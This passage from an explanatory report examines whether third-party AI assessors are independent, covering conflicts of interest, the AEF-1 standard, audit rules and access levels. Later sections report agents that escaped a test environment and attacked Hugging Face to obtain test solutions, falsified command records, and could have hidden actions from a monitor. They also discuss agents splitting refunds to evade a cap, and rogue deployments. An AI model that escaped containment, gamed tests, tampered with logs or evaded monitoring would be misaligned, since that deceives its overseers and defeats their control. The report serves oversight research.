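Insurers also struggle to act on their interest in accuracy because they cannot see whether their customers have the controls they claim, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had only learned to price the risk. They could not reduce it because they had no way to check customers' defences. Some insurers would rather avoid AI risks, and AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots,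 Tech Policy Press reports.

A nonprofit assessor can refuse developers' money and still depend on them. METR is funded by donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses a significant amount of free computing from these companies, which it needs for its evaluations and research. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that this computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Donors may create the opposite incentive, since people who give money because they fear AI may prefer to fund an organisation that keeps finding dangers.

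### When a lenient report pays

Suppose a certifier has found a serious weakness in the retailer's agent and is deciding whether to play it down. The client has a 90% chance of renewing after a lenient report and a 50% chance after a harsh one. Future business from this client is worth $2 million. If someone later exposes the report as lenient, the certifier loses $5 million.

Leniency then brings an expected gain of (0.9 − 0.5) × $2 million, or $800,000, and an expected cost of *q* × $5 million, where *q* is the chance of exposure. Leniency therefore pays if *q* is below 0.8/5, or 16%.

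In this invented example, the value of the client relationship affects the certifier's incentives more than a delay in exposure does. If the certifier also hopes to sell the client consulting work, and the relationship is worth $10 million instead of $2 million, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 80%, up from 16%. If the relationship is still worth $2 million but exposure would come five years later, and the certifier discounts future losses by 10% a year, that threshold rises from 16% to about 26%.

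The law also affects the cost of exposure. A 1995 US statute, which the accounting industry supported, made auditors in securities fraud cases liable only for their own share of the loss. Previously, each defendant could owe all of it.

The model allows only two kinds of report, whereas a real assessor can soften the wording or narrow the scope. It also ignores the certifier's conscience and any other clients who might value strictness. Finally, it treats the firm as one person, but Moore and colleagues point out that an audit partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not. A partner who expects to leave before any exposure would bear little of the $5 million.

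Finally, the client in the model can only stay or leave. A real client can also ask several assessors and choose among their answers.

### Shopping for ratings

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard warning about conflicting incentives. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would give it. Many securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings, investors relied on the ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues recount this only briefly and do not measure how often banks switched agencies or how much of the ratings inflation resulted from it.

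Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving AAA to a security that does not deserve it, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that can try all three and publish the best result has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting an AAA. A developer could do the same with three red teams if it were free to publish only one report.

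The failure was not general, however. Bangkok Post's *Cool It with Credit Ratings Critiques* argues that there is hardly any evidence of such bias in ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, although the companies that issue them pay for those too. Enron did have a respectable rating just before it went bankrupt, but the agencies had worked from audited accounts that were fraudulent. (So one assessor's failure became another's.)

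A likely reason for the difference is that corporate bonds are relatively simple and have a long record of defaults to check ratings against, whereas the mortgage securities were new and complicated. AI agents look more like the mortgage securities in this respect, and a handful of developers could provide much of an assessor's income. Segram (2026) finds that the concerns now raised in private credit, meaning loans made outside banks and public markets, closely resemble those that followed the 2008 crisis.

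### When reputation keeps an assessor strict

Many people in accounting argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the profession's main US body acknowledges the pressures on auditors but holds that they can be independent enough for users to rely on them. Raising the cost of exposure from $5 million to $20 million in the calculation above would lower the threshold from 16% to 4%, so a valuable reputation can make leniency not worth the risk.

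Andersen had such a reputation, but it was not enough. One of its clients, Waste Management, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounting data from the public. Even after these false accounts came to light, Andersen went on approving Enron's, and Enron later collapsed. Moore and colleagues found the research inconclusive on whether big firms resist pressure better because no single client matters much to them.

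They also conceded that the evidence linking hiring and firing to worse audits was only indirect, and that studies disagreed about whether consulting fees biased auditors. One critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their reply was a judgement about where the burden of proof should lie, which more data would not necessarily have settled.

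Reputation is most effective at keeping assessors careful when mistakes come to light quickly, readers can trace them to the assessor, and the people who rely on the report have a say in who gets the next job. Some claims about agents meet these conditions. An assessor who reports that nobody can hijack an agent may be proved wrong within a month, once a public competition has sent thousands of attackers at it. But a generous judgement about the retailer's logs may never face a test like that. And when an agent does fail, the assessor can blame an update made after the assessment, sometimes correctly, because agents change so often.

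### Bias without intent

The leniency described so far is deliberate, but Moore and colleagues think unconscious bias is far more common among auditors than deliberate corruption. They call the process "moral seduction". People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it, while believing that they are being fair. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors spend most of their work approving or rejecting the client's own figures.

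Small concessions can then grow. In one of their examples, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. The next year, the auditor overlooks something slightly worse, because objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering it up together. An assessor of the retailer's agent might agree to leave the parcel-tracking tool out of the test, then find it awkward to ask for its inclusion at the next renewal.

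Later experiments support part of this theory. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group. The effect is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. But these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

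In two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, people played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. Advisers gave a private estimate of the company's value and earned extra if it came close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. In the experiment that varied how advisers earned their money, these private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among buyers' advisers. The form of payment (a flat fee, a share of the outcome or the prospect of future business) made no significant difference.

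Varying how well advisers knew their clients made no significant difference either. The advisers realised that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had added about $1.1 million to their estimates, which were about $2.4 million above the experts' figure.

The experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could have missed a moderate effect of pay. A few dollars are also a poor stand-in for a $2 million account. There is better support for the finding that working for one side shifted people's private estimates even on a flat fee. If the same is true of people who assess agents, heavier penalties for dishonesty would leave much of the bias in place, because the assessors would not think of themselves as dishonest.

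Disclosing a conflict of interest may not solve the problem either, because readers still have to guess how much it affected the result. METR has disclosed that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff, NPR reported. A retailer who reads this cannot tell whether to treat a risk that METR rates "very low" as very low, low or moderate.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that investors cannot make this kind of adjustment accurately, and that disclosure could even make auditors more biased, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web. One plausible reason is that an assessor who has disclosed a conflict of interest feels freer to favour the client. Cain's dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University also describes many shortcomings of disclosure.

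The best-known practical test of disclosure is weak evidence against it. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to ban auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying by the accounting firms, it settled for making companies disclose the fees. Moore and colleagues note that the disclosure rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but it was only about a year old when Enron collapsed. Disclosure also has some use even if readers cannot correct for a conflict, because other assessors and journalists can use it to decide where to look.

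### Political and ideological conflicts

An assessor can have a conflict of interest even when the company it assesses does not pay it. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and its employees include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of its main donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic.

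Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's public but incomplete list of supporters includes neither of the two funders in Bass's account. Even if the money did flow as Bass says, that would show a possible motive but not whether it had affected any finding.

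NPR's sources estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide work in AI assessment, and Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise on the safety of leading models is still inside the companies that build them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie to a developer would exclude many of the most competent assessors.

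A shared outlook could also bias findings in either direction. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be too quick to see signs of one, or too ready to trust a developer whose leaders have the same fear. In 2026, METR accepted the conclusion of one of Anthropic's risk reports and challenged two others, a record that doesn't clearly fit either pattern.

These disagreements were about answers, but a shared outlook may have more effect on which questions assessors ask. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current laws and proposals centre on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and they warn against leaving evaluation to one ideological camp. Assessors who focus on catastrophes will give low priority to an agent that sends refunds to strangers. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake, since two of them organise a forum that tests AI in everyday use, and the forum would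 presumably benefit if the law covered more everyday uses.

Politics can affect government assessors through their budgets and appointments. A government may not welcome findings from its own institute that conflict with its policy, such as reports of security problems when it wants companies to adopt AI quickly, or reports of good security when it has promised to rein in the industry. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that supervises assessors might need protection from political shifts and funding restrictions.

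They regard political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An assessor who owns shares in a developer can sell them or hand the case to a colleague. When the conflict comes from an assessor's beliefs about which risks matter, the closest remedy is probably to add a second assessor with different beliefs and let both choose what to test.

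## What makes an assessor independent?

An assessor can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. A red team owned only by its founders may still depend on one developer's fees, and a nonprofit that refuses fees may have to let the developer redact parts of its report. The proposed rules for AI assessors cover six things: who owns the assessor, where its income comes from, who chooses it, whom it employs, who decides its methods and who controls what it publishes.

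### Six kinds of independence and the ways round them

The simplest requirement for independence concerns ownership. A developer should not own or govern its assessor, and the assessor should not own part of the developer, since it could then lose money by reporting a serious flaw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company among its criteria for evaluators. An investor can get round such rules by buying shares in the developer and funding the assessor through a charity, because the developer and the assessor then own no part of each other.

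The usual rule on income is that no payment may depend on the findings. That prevents a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still reward one by hiring the same firm again. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that the founders of an association of algorithm auditors went further and wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they examine, even though those companies may be their clients. Taken literally, this would forbid paid audits, since a fee is a financial tie. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says, by contrast, that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in older industries.

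A developer that can choose among assessors can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that no assessor can win the job by accepting a shorter test or a narrower scope. The developer could still pick the firm with the most lenient reputation. Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a government licence would not prevent this, since the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities had government certification. Using an unpaid assessor does not help much either. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one. One proposed solution is pooled funding, in which someone other than the developer picks the assessor.

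The main rule on personnel is a cooling-off period, a minimum gap between working for a developer and assessing it. Brundage and colleagues want one for people moving from developer to assessor and for people moving the other way. Someone who has just left a developer may have to judge a former team's work, and someone who hopes to join one may go easy on a future employer. A cooling-off period that covers only employment still allows consulting, or agreeing on a job that starts the day the period ends.

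Independence of method means that the assessor decides what to test and how. If the retailer picks the 1,000 emails for a test of its refund agent, it largely determines the result. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists "robust methodological independence" among the things outside assessment can add. But a developer can also shape the method indirectly, by limiting the assessor's time or access. NPR reported that SecureBio cut the scope of its work on GPT-6 Astra to fit OpenAI's short deadline.

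Finally, an assessor's editorial control prevents a developer from suppressing or rewriting a bad report, but the developer can still redact some of the evidence for its conclusions. When METR reported in November 2026 on the pace of Anthropic's AI development, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

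### AEF-1

The best-known attempt to turn these ideas into a standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, the source of the 20-business-day figure for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, founded and chairs the Forum.

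AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that the assessor fills in for each evaluation. Its conditions cover access and resources, conflicts of interest, the assessor's autonomy, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published how it meets each of them:

- It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters. If its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in the report.
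- It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports.
- Developers see a report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

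Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the system provider, usually the developer, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". For most conflicts other than control by the provider, the standard requires only disclosure, so an assessor could have several serious conflicts and still comply by reporting them all.

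### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed case against the AEF-1 standard. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) mapped the ties between AI companies, wealthy investors, their charities and the Forum's members. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026), he concluded that the standard was full of loopholes.

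Bak-Coleman begins with an invented case. A man gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from a charity that belongs to the AI company's investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The man also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

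The text supports him on recent jobs and pending offers. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was "No". Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI when he worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

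But a job offer is plainly a potential conflict of interest, so the general condition in section 2.4 should cover it. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so readers had a chance to learn of them. The weakness of a general condition is that the assessor decides what counts as a potential conflict. METR must have known where its researcher used to work, but the checklist omitted it.

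Donors' investments fall into a similar gap. Section 2.2 concerns control by the developer, so it doesn't cover a donor who merely owns shares in the developer. Section 2.4 could apply, but only if the assessor knows what its donors own. Bak-Coleman's map of such ties, which he built with a lot of help from AI, shows how influence could travel but not that it changed a finding. He answers that perception matters too, and borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of the AI companies, in which case many people would probably trust the assessment less.

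Another objection is that section 2.2 mentions only the system provider, so OpenAI could control an assessor of its competitor Anthropic without breaching the section. The closest real case Bak-Coleman gives is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic has any control over the company.

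The Forum could close these gaps by also asking about jobs in the past four years, current offers, donors' holdings and competitors' control. The pressure to keep future access is harder to address. A rule against payment that depends on the findings does not cover an invitation to test the next model, and a developer that stops inviting a critic need not give a reason. METR discloses its reasons to stay cordial with AI companies, which informs readers of the pressure but does not reduce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. On this point, the objection is to relying on any voluntary standard more than to the wording of AEF-1.

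### The September 2026 open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum had already asked for stricter rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, in September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow such evaluators. More than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

AEF-1 mostly requires disclosure, but the letter has three outright prohibitions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to breach the second prohibition, though the letter gives no figure for "significant".

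Other conditions protect evaluators from pressure during and after their work. Each company should embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, and should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering. A company may redact a report only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are few but broad, and both of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's November report would probably have qualified under the letter's terms.

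The letter's signatories include people from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and other groups that would get more work if companies agreed to its conditions. This doesn't make the conditions wrong, but the letter sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer, and several of those groups might find such a limit difficult to meet.

### Limits borrowed from financial auditing

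Drawing on older industries, Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms, cooling-off periods, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Financial auditors already work under firmer rules on what else they may sell to a client and how much of their income may come from that client.

In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans an auditor from selling certain services to a public company it audits. They include:

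- bookkeeping, and designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and human resources functions
- investment banking, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit.

Most of the list follows from the principles that auditors should not check their own work, make decisions for the client or argue its case. An auditor may still sell a client other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance. Under the Act's cooling-off rule, a firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

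An assessor that designs the refund controls for the retailer's AI agent and then certifies them is like an auditor that installs a client's accounting system and then audits that client. Sarbanes-Oxley bars an auditor from doing both for the same client, but not from designing controls for one company and auditing another.

Most limits on income from one client come from outside the United States. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, if a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outsider review its opinion. After five such years it normally has to resign. British rules set the limit at 10% for listed clients and 15% for others, and a firm that expects to exceed it regularly must give up the audit. In AI, Failure First's *AI safety lab independence criteria* proposes a much looser cap of 30% of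 revenue from any one source.

An assessor that worked only for leading developers would struggle to meet the accountants' limits. It would need at least seven clients under a 15% limit and at least ten under a 10% limit. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September 2026, and an assessor that earned the same amount from each would get 16.7% of its income from each. It would need other clients, such as retailers that use agents, or income that doesn't come from clients.

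### An assessor with three problems

Suppose an assessor gets $1.2 million of its $4 million revenue from one developer. One member of its team used to work for that developer. The assessor also sells a product that filters prompt injections out of incoming email. The developer now wants it to assess a new agent.

| Fact | Rules it breaks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of revenue from the developer | Both accounting limits, 10% and 15%. It just meets Failure First's cap. AEF-1 bars it only if the money amounts to control | Cut the developer's payments to about $494,000, or raise total revenue to $8 million without taking more from the developer |
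| A former employee on the team | A cooling-off period, if the move was recent. AEF-1 requires disclosure at most | Keep this person off the developer's assessments until the period ends |
| Shares the former employee may have kept | Anthropic's rule against equity | Sell them before the work starts, or stay off the assessment |
| A security product for sale | The open letter, if the developer is a significant customer. The Sarbanes-Oxley principle against checking one's own work, if the agent uses the product | Stop selling it to companies the assessor assesses, or sell off the product business |

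The $494,000 figure assumes that the assessor's other revenue stays at $2.8 million, so that $494,000 is 15% of a $3,294,000 total. To get down to 10%, the assessor could take only about $311,000 from the developer.

Giving up its email filter sales to the developer would reduce the assessor's financial dependence on that developer, but not enough. If the filter accounts for $500,000 of the developer's $1.2 million, the assessor would lose an eighth of its revenue and still get $700,000 of the remaining $3.5 million from the developer. That is 20%, which is above the 15% limit.

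The product also creates a conflict that none of these rules covers. If the developer doesn't buy the filter but the retailer might, the assessor gains from reporting that the agent is easily hijacked. The letter restricts only business with frontier companies, and Sarbanes-Oxley restricts only sales to the audited company. The assessor should at least disclose the conflict in the report, and could remove it by selling the product business.

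Under AEF-1 alone, this assessor could probably start work tomorrow with a long list of disclosures.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The best argument against strict independence rules is the shortage of experts with no ties to a developer. Excluding the rest might leave only assessors who are independent but miss the flaw, which could be worse for the retailer than a good assessor with a known conflict of interest.

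The scarcity of experts is a stronger argument against some independence rules than others. It is no reason to drop rules that let the assessor control its own report, forbid pay that depends on findings, or limit redactions, because these exclude no experts. They do take some control away from the developer.

How many experts a personnel rule excludes depends on whether it counts ties to a developer's competitors. Suppose there are 100 qualified experts, and 60 of them have a recent tie to exactly one of six developers, ten to each. If a tie disqualifies people only from assessing the company they are tied to, each developer still has 90 possible assessors. If ties to competitors count as well, only 40 remain. Closing the loophole about competitors by barring everyone with such a tie would therefore exclude far more experts than a cooling-off period for a company's own former staff.

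Bak-Coleman cites a compromise used by American heart specialists. A guideline panel member with ties to a company that has a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help an assessor understand a rival's agent but leave the findings to colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise. These arrangements would also make it easier to separate advice from judgement. The pool of potential assessors may also be larger than it looks, as Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate AI too.

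Limits on income are the hardest to defend now, because the market has so few large clients. A strict 10% limit might leave only assessors who depend on rich donors instead of clients. A looser cap that tightens as more companies buy assessments would be more realistic.

### Why an internal audit department doesn't qualify

A large developer or retailer may have an internal audit department that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Internal auditors call this independence, and it does protect them from an engineering manager who wants a good result. But the company still employs them, sets their budget, can dismiss them and decides whether anyone outside sees their reports. They are not independent under section 2.2 of AEF-1, because the developer controls them both organisationally and financially. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, their work is first-party assessment,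 however strict it is.

Published work on AI audits often overlooks this difference. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% were only concepts or proposals, so the figures reflect a young research field more than company practice. The review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

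An internal department is still useful to an outside assessor. *Independent evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, quotes a comment explaining that internal assessments supply the logs, databases and registers that an external auditor needs as evidence. If the retailer's internal auditors have recorded every change to the refund cap, an outsider can check a sample of the entries against the payment system instead of trying to reconstruct a year of changes from memory and old emails.

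## How much access does an independent assessor need?

An assessor can meet every condition of independence and still learn very little, because the company being assessed usually decides what the assessor sees. Suppose the retailer hires an assessor with no ties to anyone, gives it a test account and lets it email the refund agent for three days. The assessor can report how the agent handled those emails, but not whether the agent paid strangers last month, whether someone raised the refund cap in the spring, or whether the developer already knew of a weakness in the model. The retailer can therefore get a good report by withholding evidence, without putting any pressure on the assessor.

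Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer that gives an assessor more access usually negotiates a separate contract, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

### What each kind of access adds

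The minimum access is the public interface, the website or API that customers use. It shows whether an attack works on the product as sold. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do without them, and that request limits may keep the assessor from collecting enough results. A provider might block the account long before the assessor had made the thousands of attempts needed to rule out a low success rate. With only this access, the assessor also cannot start until the product is on sale.

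An assessor who can test the model without safeguards can separate the model's own resistance to attacks from the protection the safeguards add. An outside assessor who could test Fable 5.1 only with Anthropic's extra probes switched on would not have known how much more vulnerable the model would be if an attacker bypassed them.

Many models write a reasoning trace while working through a task, before they answer. Charnock and colleagues note that traces help an assessor tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing or underperforming. Traces can also show why an agent acted as it did. If the retailer's agent refunds £180 in two payments, each below the £100 limit, the payment log shows both refunds, and the trace may show whether the agent forgot the first or split the money on purpose.

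A case from July 2026 shows how much an assessor's access can matter. Agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described their goal as stealing test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), whose outside investigators also had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored.

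Internal logs and transcripts record what agents read, wrote and did. Because they cover real use, they partly avoid the problem that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. An assessor with the retailer's logs could count every refund above the cap in the past year. But the count depends on accurate logs, and an agent may interfere with them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it found were small experiments.

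Training checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points during training. An assessor can compare them to find out when a behaviour appeared, and can search the training data for the cause. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research, which assesses AI models for deceptive behaviour, plans to use checkpoints and training data at OpenAI to examine the claim that training did not reward models for working against their developers. In the retailer's case, an assessor could use this kind of evidence to settle whether the habit of splitting refunds came from the developer's training or from the retailer's own instructions, but probably could not settle it from the finished model alone.

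Source code shows how the controls around an agent work, including routes that no test tried. In July and August 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified the fixes. To confirm fixes, an assessor also needs access after the review.

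An assessor can interview staff to learn how they apply a written procedure in practice and which records are available to request. The Hugging Face investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents worked together so readily. Interviews are weak evidence on their own because employees can be mistaken, loyal or worried about their jobs, so an assessor should look for a document or test that confirms what they say.

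Less technical access is sometimes more useful. To find out whether the retailer's agent is safe to leave running overnight, an assessor would probably learn more from a year of payment records and the history of changes to the refund cap than from the model's inner workings.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

"We gave the assessor access" doesn't specify how much access, so researchers have proposed two scales. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access an assessor can receive. Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels.

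The access levels treat access to the model, information about it, and time separately. With black-box access, the assessor can only send requests and read the output, which sometimes includes the reasoning trace. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives the assessor full access to the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further. Further training lets the assessor check whether an ability that seems absent is merely hidden.

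| Level | What the assessor has | What it can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Basic assurance, and a list of the weaknesses found from outside | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | More targeted tests of what the model can do and where it is weak | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate estimate of the model's risks | "More innovative" |
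| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides | Limited confidence, mainly about one system | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer claims taken on trust than at AAL-2 | More confidence about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
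| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception | A finding that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The quoted phrases in the last column come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define this in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues themselves matched their levels to the code's wording, and they expect the standards to change. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significantly more capable model, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results.

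Time matters at any level of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with more than 20 business days can design tests for the particular model, find mistakes in them and run them again. A team with less time may miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

The levels on the two scales do not correspond. An assessor with AL3 access to a model might not know who in the company can switch off its safeguards, though an AAL-2 audit is supposed to cover such things. Neither scale was made for the retailer's case, where the developer can give complete access to its model but only the retailer can show an assessor the refund tool.

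No auditor can currently provide AAL-4 assurance, which requires ruling out serious deception by the company. The auditor would need to know that the company had not kept a second set of logs, tested a different model from the one it deployed, or told its staff what to say. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible. Until those succeed, every audit of a leading developer depends partly on trusting what the company says.

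### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of broader access. METR wanted to know whether AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' reasoning traces. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company's work was progressing.

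METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft of that report a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. The assessment covered each company from 16 February to 16 March, rather than one model before its release. This suits internal agents, which can cause harm long before any customer sees them.

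The companies kept a good deal of control. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

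METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these choices. The option to leave quietly may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, since nobody could compel them. METR wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public, and has since published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI during its development.

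### Six days at OpenAI
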